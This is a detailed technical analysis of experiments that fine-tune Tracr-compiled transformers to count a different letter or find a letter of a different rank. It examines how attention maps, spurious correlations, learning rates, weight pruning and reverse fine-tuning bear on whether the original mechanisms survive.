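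This problem is worse for cosine similarity computed over a whole map, because squaring the entries gives the most weight to the largest ones. Six of the eight rows in the compiled map put 1.00 on BOS. If the program switched completely to b's, the other two rows would both change, but the whole-map cosine would still be about 0.95. *ALPS* (2025) compared four measures for finding the heads that matter to a task, and cosine similarity performed worst, probably because a measure of overall similarity can overlook large local shifts. Its own score compares the parameters of heads rather than their maps, but cosine similarity gives the largest entries the most weight in both cases.

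Attention mass can also mislead, because it depends on how many tokens of each kind there are. In the row that reads both letters, every a and every b gets a weight of 1/6, but the a-mass is 0.50 and the b-mass is 0.33 because there are more a's. Dividing each letter's mass by the number of times the letter appears removes this effect. It also helps to compare the mass with what a head with no preference would produce. Uniform attention over the eight tokens would give an a-mass of 0.375, half the compiled value. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) uses both per-token weights and a uniform baseline in a synthetic task with 5,000 tokens, about half of which share a tag with the query. Uniform attention gives each token a weight of 0.0002, and a head that reads only the matching half gives each of those tokens 0.0004.

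The example string can also mislead because its second letter is itself an a. If fine-tuning made this position attend only to itself, the a-mass would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, and the head would appear better at finding a's even though it was no longer selecting for them. Perlman and colleagues saw a similar effect in their model's last layer, where attention between matching words increased after fine-tuning. They attributed the increase to tokens attending to themselves, since every token matches itself. For the counter, the remedy is to include strings with other letters in second place.

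Even the best summary of the attention map is not enough to determine the model's answer. In the row that attends to both letters, the weight on BOS is 1/6, which the original MLP would convert into a count of 5, the total number of a's and b's. The correct count of b's is 2, so a fine-tuned model with this map could answer correctly only if some other part of the model had also changed.

### What a careful comparison controls for

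Before fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the weights Tracr had compiled, because most of those weights are 0, which tends to make training unstable. They kept the noise low enough not to hurt the model's performance. But the attention weights in a compiled row are even only because their scores are exactly tied. If noise raises the score of one "a" by one point, that "a" gets 2.7 times the attention weight of each of the others, and the count stays correct as long as the weight on BOS doesn't change. An uneven row after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of training only if the row was still even after the noise was added. The comparison needs maps from the compiled model, the compiled model with noise, and the fine-tuned model.

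The noise and the order of the training examples are both random. A program generates its random choices from a number called a seed, and repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds shows whether a change in the map is typical or an accident of one run. Testing more input strings on the same fine-tuned model can't show this. Jain and colleagues checked the counter's maps on three different strings, which helps to rule out an unusual string but not an unusual training run.

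Attention maps can be quite stable across separately trained models. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared several BERT models and found that their attention weights differed far less than their internal representations, both before and after fine-tuning. The distances between the attention weights were only 0.0002 to 0.0004, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a row that divides a total of 1 among many tokens consists mostly of small numbers. For the counter, the spread in a-mass and b-mass across seeds would be a more useful yardstick.

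The test strings should also be new to the model. Long random strings almost always are, because nine letters can form more than 10⁴³ strings of 46 letters. But they can form only about 4.8 million strings of seven letters, and Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning used 960,000 examples, in 10,000 steps of 96. If all of those examples had seven letters, any given seven-letter test string would have had about an 18% chance of being among them.

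Because of the spurious correlation, the researcher needs two sets of test strings, one with the correlation and one without it. In the correlated data, the number of b's always exceeds the number of a's by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1, a model can count the a's, add 1 and always be right. Its attention map could be identical to the compiled one, and its answers would look like successful learning. On BOS c a b a d b a, which breaks the correlation, the same model would answer 4 instead of 2. The researcher should therefore show maps and accuracy together for both sets.

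Plot labels should also distinguish the test strings from the training data. Jain and colleagues use one symbol for the share of correlated strings in the fine-tuning data and another for their share in the test data, but one caption, under the detailed maps of block 1, uses the test symbol when describing the fine-tuning.

A simple rule can serve as a control for attention heads. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes research on whether BERT's heads attend from the words that a negation covers to the negating word, such as "no". The research compared the heads with a baseline that always attends a fixed distance away. Several heads beat this baseline even before fine-tuning, so their attention reflected more than the usual distance between the words. For the counter, the natural baseline is a head that attends equally to every letter.

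Finally, the comparison has to cover the whole map, even though only one row of the compiled counter, the index-1 row, produces the answer. After fine-tuning, a different position might attend to the b's while the index-1 row stays the same, and a plot of that row alone would show no change. The index-0 row already attends to the b's before training, so a researcher who noticed this only in the fine-tuned map could easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

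## What happened when a compiled counter was trained to count another letter?

The compiled counter learned to count b's only at the two highest learning rates, and only if some of its training strings broke the spurious correlation between a's and b's. When every training string followed the correlation, the fine-tuned models scored 94% or more on test strings that also followed it and about 2% or less on strings that didn't. In those models, block 1 was still reading the a's.

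### The training data and the shortcut

Jain and colleagues took the three-block counter, with slight noise already added to its weights, and trained it for 10,000 steps to count b's. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. This method is less prone to sudden gradient spikes on compiled models than methods that adapt the step size for each weight. The learning rate rose steadily over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to about a hundredth of its peak. The four rates tested (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) are the peaks, so the average rate during a run was about half as high.

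Jain and colleagues also varied the share of training strings with the spurious correlation, using seven values from 0 to 1. In these strings, the b's outnumber the a's by a constant q, so the model can answer correctly by counting the a's and adding q. The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on two sets of strings, one in which every string had the correlation and one in which none did.

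Jain and colleagues classify an old capability by its relevance to the new task. Suppose the capability computes f(x) from a string x, and fine-tuning adds a further step g, which they call a wrapper. The capability is "strongly relevant" if g(f(x)) is correct for the whole new task, and "weakly relevant" if g(f(x)) is correct only for the strings in the fine-tuning data. Here f counts the a's and g adds q, so counting a's is weakly relevant when the training strings have the correlation. Without the correlation, no useful g exists, because the number of a's in a random string is a poor predictor of the number of b's.

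The shortcut is probably also easier to reach from the compiled weights. In the row that reads the a's, each b starts with a score 100 points lower than an a's, so it has practically no weight. A small change in a token's score changes its attention weight A at the rate A(1 − A). This rate is 0.19 for an a with a weight of 0.25 but practically 0 for a b, so the gradient hardly pushes that row towards the b's. Adding q requires only a change to the later step that converts the head's output into a count, and the softmax does not block that change. This would help explain why the lower learning rates did so badly without the correlation, although the experiment does not test the explanation.

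### The maps and the accuracies

Jain and colleagues published block 1's map for every learning rate, both for training data without the correlation and for training data in which every string had it. The table below combines their descriptions of the maps with the models' accuracy at counting b's.

| Peak learning rate | Correlated share of training strings | What block 1 reads | Accuracy on uncorrelated tests | Accuracy on correlated tests |
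|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | compiled pattern distorted | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | 0 | a's and b's | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.001 | 0 | a's | 27.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | a's | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | a's | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | a's, and almost no b's | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 1 | a's | 2.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | a's | 0.2% | 98.3% |

At 0.001 without the correlation, the map still shows attention to the a's and almost none to the b's. The map is a better guide here than the model's 27.2% accuracy, because guessing can produce scores of this size. On strings of 45 random letters from a nine-letter alphabet, a model that always answered 5 would be right about 19% of the time, and on shorter strings the best single guess does better. A model that could count b's in a quarter of all strings should also do about as well on the correlated tests, but this one scored 1.2%.

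However, the same model had lost much of its ability to count a's. It was correct on 54.6% of the correlated test strings and only 25.7% of the uncorrelated ones. So block 1 can keep reading the a's even when the model no longer outputs their number. The lowest learning rate, 0.0001, reduced accuracy on the old task even more, to 32.6% and 10.6%, although smaller steps should generally keep a model closer to its starting point.

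At 0.01 without the correlation, block 1 attends to b's as well as a's, and the model counts b's almost perfectly. The appendix text describes the model as attending "primarily" to b's, while the captions describe the b's as an addition and stress that the a's still receive attention. Under either description, the compiled way of counting cannot explain the model's answers. The string in most of the published plots has three a's and five b's, so a row that gave equal weight to BOS and these eight letters would produce a count of 8 instead of 5.

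To answer 5, the model needs some way to separate the b's from the a's after attending to both. For example, fine-tuning might give the b's a value of their own, so that the head passes on the total attention on the b's, 5/9, along with the attention on BOS, 1/9. Dividing 5/9 by 1/9 gives 5. The attention map can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't show values.

This model never gave the correct number of a's for the uncorrelated test strings. Jain and colleagues nevertheless consider the capability to count a's "likely still present", because the model still attends to the a's. That claim needs support from other methods, such as pruning weights or retraining the model on its original task.

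At a learning rate of 0.1 without the correlation, the model counted b's perfectly on both test sets, but its attention map no longer resembled the compiled one. Jain and colleagues conclude that training had damaged the compiled mechanism and that the model had learned the task in a different way. The large steps alone can't account for the damage, because at the same learning rate with fully correlated data, the model still attended to the a's. It could do well on those data without changing what block 1 read, so training put little pressure on block 1 to change.

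The model's answer was correct for the b's in every uncorrelated string and for the a's in none, so none of these strings had equal numbers of a's and b's. About one in eight strings of 45 random letters would have such a tie, so the test set was probably not a plain random sample. The absence of ties is convenient because no answer can be correct for both tasks.

### How much correlation it takes

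Real training data are rarely either free of a spurious regularity or completely governed by it. The intermediate shares show how many exceptions a model needs before it learns the intended task. This table gives the accuracy at counting b's in uncorrelated test strings:

| Correlated share of training strings | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
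| 0.2 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 95.9% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.6 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 100.0% | 39.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the model learned to count b's even when only a tenth of the training strings broke the correlation, though that was still about 96,000 of 960,000 strings. At 0.01, the same number of exceptions gave only 39.3% accuracy, but twice as many gave 97.0%. At 0.001, the model never learned the task. It already used the shortcut when half the strings were correlated, scoring 90.9% on correlated tests and 2.3% on uncorrelated ones. Low learning rates are the usual choice for fine-tuning, and here they made the model much more likely to use the shortcut.

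Jain and colleagues also published block 1's attention maps at a learning rate of 0.01 for correlated shares of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The b's receive less attention as the share rises, and almost none when it reaches 1. These maps show that the attention pattern also changes at intermediate shares, though less than at 0, whereas the figure caption in the main text says it changes only with "zero spurious correlation". That figure compares only shares of 0 and 1.

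Accuracy stays above 95% up to a share of 0.8 and then collapses, rather than declining along with the attention. A model can therefore count b's well while giving them relatively little attention. Suppose each b gets half as much weight as BOS. Dividing the mass on the b's by the weight on BOS would then give half the correct count, which a later layer could double. The model can still count correctly if the rest of the network can recover the number of b's from the head's output, and a faint column in the map may be enough for that. The map is most informative at the far end of the series, where the b's have almost disappeared.

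### What accuracy on correlated strings conceals

The two models trained at 0.01 with correlated shares of 0 and 1 scored 96.3% and 98.3%, respectively, on correlated test strings. On uncorrelated strings, they scored 98.8% and 0.2%. The second model can't count b's, but someone testing only on correlated strings would choose it over the first.

Such a mistake is easy to make because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share their regularities. The researchers knew which regularity to remove from the uncorrelated test set because they had planted it themselves, but in an ordinary dataset it might go unnoticed.Mistakes of this kind can be spotted in the attention map without knowing the regularity, as long as we know that the correct answer depends on the b's and that block 1 of the compiled model attends to the letters being counted. If block 1 attends to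 the a's and ignores the b's after fine-tuning, a high score needs another explanation, and the a's are an obvious place to look.

I would put less weight on the map alone, because information about the b's could reach the answer by another path. Block 0's idle head probably spreads its attention evenly over the whole string. If fine-tuning gave the b's a value of 1 in that head, its output would be the fraction of tokens that are b's, or 5/45 in the main display string. The model could work out the count from this fraction and the string's length. The published maps for the counter cover only blocks 1 and 2, but even a map of block 0 would not reveal this change, because the attention would stay the same. The model with the shortcut scored only 0.2%, so it clearly wasn't counting b's by this or any other path.

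The map also doesn't show what the model does with the a's once it has read them. After fully correlated training at 0.1, the model answered with the number of a's itself on 35.8% of the uncorrelated strings, and at 0.01 it did so on 4.2%. A model that always added a nonzero q would never give that answer, so "count the a's and add q" describes these models well on correlated strings but doesn't fully describe what they do elsewhere. The published accuracies measure how often an answer matched the number of a's or the number of b's. The share of answers equal to the number of a's plus q would have tested the shortcut more directly.

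### Three strings, compared by eye

The visual evidence comes from very few inputs. Most of the plots use the same 45-token string, and the main text shows only its first 11 tokens, which include one a and three b's. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern on two more strings, but each has only two a's and one b, so attention to b's could appear in only one column. In both strings, the last 34 tokens contain neither letter. That would happen in only about one in 5,000 random strings, so much of each plot is probably padding. But the three strings do differ usefully, because b's outnumber a's in the main string and a's outnumber b's in the other two. No single q fits all three, so the pattern held on at least one string that breaks the correlation.

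Jain and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not report attention masses for the a's and b's, which makes partial changes hard to judge. In the compiled model, each a in the main string should have a weight of 0.25. If the row also attended equally to the five b's, each a's weight would drop to 0.11, and the a columns would look much fainter even though the a's attention scores had not fallen. The colour scale stops at 0.5, so a weight of 0.6 on BOS would presumably look the same as a weight of 1.00. This is a serious limitation because the model originally computed its answer from the weight on BOS.

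The caption that uses the test symbol for the training data is a smaller problem, because the other figures make its meaning fairly clear. They show the same string in every panel and label the panels by training data.

The accuracies may also contain a copying error, because the four results for a rate of 0.0001 and a correlated share of 0.9 are identical to those for a rate of 0.001 and a share of 0.8. Each setting has only one set of results, with no indication of how much they would vary between training runs, so small differences, such as the dip to 95.9% at a share of 0.5, may be due to chance. The gap between 98.8% and 0.2% is far too large to dismiss as chance, and it agrees with the clearest difference between the maps.

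### Later work on compiled models

No work published up to early December 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment of fine-tuning a compiled transformer on a new task and comparing its attention maps before and after. In the closest work, *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled two algorithms into graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph attends only to the nodes connected to it. The algorithms were breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths.

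Saldyt and Kambhampati then trained the compiled networks further on the same algorithms, which the networks already computed perfectly. Average accuracy fell to about 81% for one and 82% for the other, with standard deviations of about 15 percentage points. Some runs stayed close to perfect, and the outcome depended heavily on the order of the training examples. The two researchers attribute the drift partly to the randomness of training on small batches and partly to the sparse compiled weights, which pass critical information through single numbers. They also cite earlier work in which a transformer with a compiled logic algorithm moved away from the correct solution when trained further.

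Other recent projects use compiled weights for different purposes. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled one, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into a language model's weights without any training. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compare mechanisms using compiled transformers, whose mechanisms are already known.

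The drift that Saldyt and Kambhampati found occurred without any new task. Some of the counter's drop in accuracy on a's, to 25.7% at a learning rate of 0.001, may therefore have come from the fragility of compiled weights and not from learning about b's. A simple control would be to train the compiled counter for another 10,000 steps on counting a's, with the same noise and learning rates. Any change in its attention map or accuracy would show how much disruption to expect from further training alone.

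## What happened to a compiled program with two linked attention steps?

Jain and colleagues also compiled a program that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, then fine-tuned the model to find a letter of a different rank. One attention layer ranks the letters, and a later one reads out the letter with the right rank. At the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, fine-tuning preserved the ranking and changed only the readout. Higher rates distorted the ranking and usually lowered accuracy, though the model still reached 99.3% at the highest rate.

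### Ranking, marking and reading

With the variables renamed, the program runs as follows:

```
greater = select(tokens, tokens, <)
count   = selector_width(greater)
mark    = (count == 4)
read    = select(mark, indices, ==)
output  = aggregate(read, tokens)
```

The program treats a as the largest letter, followed by b, c and so on. In the first line, each letter selects all the letters that come before it in the alphabet, and the second line counts them. The fifth-largest letter has four letters ahead of it, so the third line marks the letter with a count of 4. No letter occurs twice in a string, so there are no ties. The last two lines work much as they do in the counter. The position with index 1 selects the marked position, but here it copies the letter itself.

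Lindner and colleagues use almost the same program to sort a string, but theirs has no mark and moves every letter to the position given by its count. Jain and colleagues call their ranking step "sorting", although it leaves the letters where they are.

Under Tracr's rules, the head in block 0 compares the letters, and block 0's MLP converts the weight on BOS into a count. Block 1's attention layer is unused, and its MLP adds the mark. The head in block 2 then reads the marked letter, so Jain and colleagues' plots show the ranking in block 0 and the reading in block 2.

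### The two predicted maps

Most of the published plots for this task use the string k e h w m g u a t d. Leaving out the padding at the end, block 0's map should look like this:

| Attending letter | Letters it attends to | Count | Weight on BOS and on each of those letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | e, h, g, a, d | 5 | 0.17 |
| e | a, d | 2 | 0.33 |
| h | e, g, a, d | 4 | 0.20 |
| w | all nine others | 9 | 0.10 |
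| m | k, e, h, g, a, d | 6 | 0.14 |
| g | e, a, d | 3 | 0.25 |
| u | k, e, h, m, g, a, t, d | 8 | 0.11 |
| a | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| t | k, e, h, m, g, a, d | 7 | 0.13 |
| d | a | 1 | 0.50 |

The column for "a" has an entry in the row for each of the other letters, and the column for "w" is empty. The rest of the map looks like random scatter because the letters aren't in alphabetical order. Sorting the rows and columns alphabetically would turn the scatter into a solid triangle below the diagonal, which would make any damage much easier to spot.

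Only h has a count of 4, so only h is marked. In block 2, the e has index 1 and puts all of its attention (1.00) on h. The k has index 0 and puts 0.11 on each of the nine unmarked letters, while the other rows put all of their attention on BOS. Lindner and colleagues note that a head can pass on a category such as a letter only if it never attends to more than one token. The k's row breaks this rule and produces a mixture of nine letters, but this doesn't affect the answer if it is read from the e's position.

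Jain and colleagues' appendix describes the ranking map in the opposite direction from the program, with each token "attended by the tokens which are greater". Their sample input shows that the program's direction is correct. For b d a f h m x p q n, they give the answer h, and four of the input's letters come before h in the alphabet. Counting the letters that come after would give m.

The task description doesn't specify the new rank, but one check in the appendix pairs the fifth-largest letter with the seventh. Finding the seventh only requires changing the 4 in the program's third line to a 6. The ranking map stays the same, and in block 2 the e's attention moves from h to m. Neither head needs new weights, because only the lookup table in block 1's MLP changes.

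### How an error in block 0 reaches block 2

A single wrong cell in the ranking map can redirect the reading map. Suppose training makes the h attend to k as well as to the four letters ahead of it. Its count rises to 5, which leaves no letter with a count of 4, so block 1 marks nothing and the e's row in block 2 puts all its attention on BOS. If the g attends to itself instead, with the same weights in block 2, both g and h have a count of 4, and the e gives each of them 0.50 of its attention.

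The error in block 0 can also be too small to notice. The h gets a count of 4 because its weight on BOS is 0.200, and a weight of 0.167 would give a count of 5. If the MLP switches from 4 to 5 halfway between these weights, at 0.183, then a drop of only about 0.11 points in BOS's score is enough to produce the wrong count, compared with a compiled gap of 100 points.

A changed map in block 2 can therefore come from block 0's attention, from the MLPs in blocks 0 and 1, or from block 2's own query-key weights. Block 0's map helps separate these causes, but the count can still be wrong when that map looks intact.

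### The maps after fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues plotted both maps at all four learning rates, after training with and without the spurious correlation. Under this correlation, the new target is a fixed number of letters after the old one in the alphabet, so a model can find the fifth-largest letter and shift it. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the ranking map kept its compiled pattern and the reading map moved to the correct new letter. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the ranking map was distorted and the reading map missed its target.

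Either map would be misleading by itself. Block 0's map at 0.0001 suggests that fine-tuning changed nothing, although the model now gives different answers. Block 2's maps at the higher rates suggest that the reading head broke, but it may still be following the mark as compiled, with the mark now on the wrong letter or missing. Jain and colleagues blame the reading failure on the damaged ranking, which is plausible, but they did not test whether block 2 would read correctly given the original ranking.

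The explanation for 0.0001 has a similar gap. Jain and colleagues write that training changed the "reading function", but the map would look the same if block 1's MLP had moved the mark and the head had not changed. Plotting the mark's slot in the residual stream could help distinguish the two explanations.

Jain and colleagues also plotted the internal activations of the MLPs. The compiled ranking pattern survived there at a rate of 0.0001 but not at the other rates, as in the attention maps. They compared the attention maps for 0.0001 and 0.01 on two more strings and found the same contrast. A further check changed the spurious correlation. Its caption mentions several input strings, but the plot's labels show only the string from the main figure, so the check adds less than the caption suggests.

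### High accuracy without the ranking

Jain and colleagues conclude that distorting the ranking leads to poor performance on the new task. Their accuracy figures support this at only two of the three higher rates. The table covers models trained without the correlation, with the counter's results for comparison:

| Peak learning rate | Ranking map | Accuracy on uncorrelated tests | Accuracy on correlated tests | Counter's accuracy on uncorrelated tests |
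|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | distorted | 99.3% | 34.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.01 | distorted | 52.6% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.001 | distorted | 28.5% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.0001 | preserved | 91.1% | 82.6% | 28.7% |

The model that scored best on uncorrelated strings had a distorted ranking map and a reading map that missed the right letter. A distorted map is therefore not enough to predict failure. It shows that the model no longer uses the compiled method in its original form, but the model may have found another method.

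Each figure comes from a single training run, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance. Jain and colleagues trained seven models at each rate, with different shares of correlated strings. On uncorrelated tests, all seven models at 0.0001 scored between 88.6% and 97.1%, and all seven at 0.001 scored between 14.0% and 28.5%. At 0.1, six of the seven scored above 92%. The results at 0.01 were much less regular. They rose from 46.0% to 92.6% as the correlated share went from 0.2 to 0.5, then fell to 11.1% at 0.9.

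Accuracy is therefore high at the smallest and largest step sizes and low in between. Training probably adapted the compiled mechanism at the smallest step sizes, and destroyed and replaced it at the largest. At 0.001, training may have broken the ranking without replacing it within 10,000 steps. Training that model for longer would test this, because its accuracy should eventually recover if the explanation is right.

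The score of 28.5% at 0.001 may not reflect any ability to rank letters. If the target is the seventh of ten random letters in alphabetical order, a model could answer r when the string contains it, otherwise q, and so on back through the alphabet. It would be right about 34% of the time without comparing the ranks of any two letters.

At 0.1, the model must get the answer some other way, possibly without a ranking step. The answer depends only on which letters are present, not on their order. A head that attends evenly to every token could pass on that information, and a later MLP could learn which letter to name for each combination. The published results don't show whether the model does this.

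The replacement also seems to be less general than the compiled method. A model that still ranked the letters should do about equally well on both kinds of test string, but this one dropped from 99.3% to 34.5% on correlated strings and output the old target on 20.3% of them. If the fixed distance is three letters, as in the appendix's extra check, about 18% of random ten-letter strings would be correlated. The training set probably excluded them, and the model never learned to handle them. When a fifth of the training strings were correlated, accuracy at 0.1 was 92.0% on correlated tests and 97.1% on uncorrelated ones.

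This drop matters because a model can look different inside and still follow the same steps. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting program into a smaller residual stream, the model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8. The compressed model apparently stored each letter's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot vector. A similar harmless change of format could also change a plot of the fine-tuned model, but it wouldn't explain the failure on correlated strings.

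### Why the counter behaved differently

At 0.0001, the counter failed to learn its new task, while the ranking model learned its own and kept the compiled ranking intact. The two models differed even more when every training string had the correlation. The counter took the shortcut and scored 0.2% on uncorrelated tests. The ranking model scored 88.6%, so it had mostly learned the real task even though the shortcut always worked in training.

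The likely reason is that the shortcut is harder to learn here. Shifting the old answer along the alphabet means changing the output for each possible letter, whereas finding the new rank takes only two changes in one lookup table. The mark is removed from a count of 4 and added to a count of 6. By Jain and colleagues' definition, the old capability is only weakly relevant, because the fifth-largest letter doesn't determine the seventh. But the definition is based only on the program's final answer, and the ranking step is useful for finding a letter of any rank.

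This doesn't explain why the counter failed at 0.0001 even without the correlation. Switching from a's to b's would also take only two changes in a lookup table. The softmax's weak gradient isn't a sufficient explanation either. The ranking model's decisive row puts 1.00 on a single letter, so it should be even harder to move than the counter's, yet its attention shifted at the lowest rate.

The two models may respond differently to the same learning rate, since the size of each step also depends on the gradients. The ranking head has to keep 325 pairs of letters in order, while the counter's main selector has only two matching pairs of index and mark. This could be why a rate of 0.01 distorted the ranking but left the counter attending to the a's.

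## Does an unchanged map show that the old mechanism survives?

An unchanged map shows that a head still attends to the same tokens, but not that the rest of the model still uses that information to produce the old answer. Jain and colleagues use the maps as one of several kinds of evidence that fine-tuning leaves old capabilities largely intact. The other evidence supports that conclusion for only some of the compiled counters whose block 1 still attends to the a's.

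### The wrapper hypothesis

When a capability no longer gives the right answers, fine-tuning could delete it, strengthen a different one that takes over, or leave it in place and add a small change on top. Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning usually adds a small change, called a wrapper, such as the step that adds q in a counter trained on fully correlated strings.

If that is right, four things should be true of the fine-tuned counter. Block 1 should still attend to the a's. Removing the wrapper should bring back the old answers. The number of a's should still be available inside the model, even though it outputs a different number. And a little training on the old task should be enough to restore it. The published maps confirm the first prediction, but they would look the same if training had left block 1's attention unchanged but destroyed everything after it.

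Jain and colleagues say a model has a "capability" if a linear layer trained on the output of some block can produce the right answers, whether or not the model itself uses that information. A model can therefore have a capability and still get every question on the old task wrong. This definition is sensible for checking whether a dangerous skill is really gone, since an attacker might recover whatever remains, but it is less useful for finding out how the model now arrives at its answers.

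### Deleting one weight

To look for the wrapper, Jain and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model on the old task and measured its loss, which here means its error at counting a's. They then multiplied each weight w by the gradient of this loss with respect to that weight. Deleting a weight means setting it to 0, which changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

If the product of a weight and its gradient is large and positive, removing the weight should make the model better at the old task. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4 has a product of 0.2, so deleting it should lower the loss by about 0.2. With a gradient of −0.4, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.2. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly with the weight, which is often wrong for a change this large, so the researchers still have to delete the weight and test the model.

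In the compiled counter trained on correlated data, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. This is the best evidence for a wrapper. Deleting one weight can't build a counter, so nearly everything needed to count a's must already have been there. Jain and colleagues also plotted the model's answers after the deletion and found a range of different counts, so the gain did not come from repeating one common answer.

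The search uses the correct answers to the old task to pick the weight to delete, so it might find a deletion that helps by chance even in a model with no old counter. A gain of 60 points seems far too large to be chance, but running the same search on a model that never counted a's would be a useful control.

Judging by the labels on the plot of answers, the deleted weight seems to be in block 1's value matrix for the model trained at 0.01, and in block 1's key matrix for the one trained at 0.001. If so, the wrapper is inside the same head whose map looks unchanged. A value weight doesn't affect that head's map, and a key weight may change it too little to notice. For example, to raise the answer from 3 to 4 on a string with three a's, the attention on BOS only has to fall from 0.25 to 0.20, which raises the attention on each a from 0.25 to about 0.27.

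### Probes and reverse fine-tuning

A linear probe is a single layer of weights trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors, in this case the number of a's, while the model itself stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the number in an easily extracted form. Jain and colleagues describe probes only for models that learned to count through ordinary training. For the compiled counter, they plotted the MLP activations, which still responded distinctly to the a's after training at 0.01 and 0.001. Later layers may ignore the information that either method finds, which is also a weakness of the attention map.

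Reverse fine-tuning tests how easily the old behaviour comes back. Jain and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned counter on its original task, always at a lower learning rate than in fine-tuning. As a control, they took a model that started out counting b's and trained it to count a's. The fine-tuned counter recovered quickly, even at a learning rate of 0.0001. The control succeeded only at 0.01 and needed more steps.

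The attention maps after reverse fine-tuning depend on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning. When Jain and colleagues had fine-tuned the counter at a rate of 0.01, retraining it at 0.0001 brought back the old map. When they had fine-tuned it at 0.1, the old map did not return, even with retraining rates of 0.001 and 0.01. They found the same contrast on all three test strings.

In the successful case, retraining ran for as many steps as fine-tuning but at a hundredth of the learning rate. If the gradients were similar in size, retraining could move the weights only about a hundredth as far, so it can't simply have reversed the fine-tuning. Most of what the model needed to count a's was probably still in place after fine-tuning.

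However, the captions for these maps do not give the share of correlated strings in the fine-tuning data. If every string had the correlation, block 1 attended to the a's all along and fine-tuning had little to restore. If none did, fine-tuning had to remove the attention to the b's again, which would be a more impressive result.

Accuracy figures could help here, but the table that reports them has faulty headings. It uses the same four column headings twice without explaining how the two halves differ. Read literally, its first row also says that the model gives the correct number of a's on 96.5% of the correlated test strings and the correct number of b's on 100% of them, which is impossible because the two numbers are never equal in those strings. Swapping the middle two headings in each half would remove the contradiction throughout the table, but this is a guess, and it would not explain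 how the halves differ. The case for recovery in the compiled counter therefore rests on the published curves and maps.

Models that learned their skills through training give similar results. In small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar, after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved counting of the old letter. Jain and colleagues also trained story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, the share of stories with twists rose from 12% to 56% in one of these models, and from 12% to 31% in a control that had never seen twists in its original training. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories, so the final gap between the two models may be only four stories.

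### A surviving map without a working counter

Block 1 still reads the a's in all four of these fine-tuned counters, yet they differ in whether deleting weights uncovers the old count:

| Peak learning rate | Training strings | Accuracy at counting a's on uncorrelated tests | Did deletion reveal a small wrapper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | all correlated | 4.2% | yes |
| 0.001 | all correlated | 10.3% | yes |
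| 0.1 | all correlated | 35.8% | no |
| 0.001 | none correlated | 25.7% | no |

The two models with a recoverable counter have the lowest accuracy on the old task. This would make sense if they count the a's correctly and then add q, which makes the answer wrong. Therefore, neither low accuracy nor an unchanged map is enough to show whether the old mechanism still works.

The model in the last row is the hardest for the wrapper hypothesis to explain. Its map looks preserved, but it counts a's correctly in only about a quarter of the uncorrelated strings, and no single deletion restores its ability to count. The map covers only part of the compiled program. It suggests that block 0 still marks the a's and block 1 still finds them, but the MLP in block 1 must then convert the head's output into a count. That conversion leaves little room for error, so a slight drift in the value weights or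 the MLP could ruin the count without changing the map.

The leftover attention may mean that the number of a's still influences the answer through a later step that training has altered. Or it may have no effect on the answer because later weights no longer use the head's output.

Training is unlikely to remove such a residue. If nothing uses a head's output, changing the head does not affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and its weights don't change. Even when later layers use the output, the 100-point gaps in the compiled scores block most of the gradient to the query and key weights. An unchanged map is therefore likely whether or not later layers still use the head, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

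Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, could show whether the old mechanism survives or only its attention pattern does. The test would use two strings of equal length with the same number of b's, one with three a's and the other with five. The fine-tuned model would run on the first string, but with the output of block 1's head at the second letter replaced by its output from the second string. If the old count still feeds the answer in its original form, the answer should rise by 2. If the attention pattern is only a leftover, the answer should stay the same. Any other change would suggest that the model has found a new use for the a's.

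Adding two a's to the input would be a worse test, because information about them could also reach the answer through another head. A related method changes the attention weights themselves. Jain and colleagues do not report either kind of intervention on the compiled counter.

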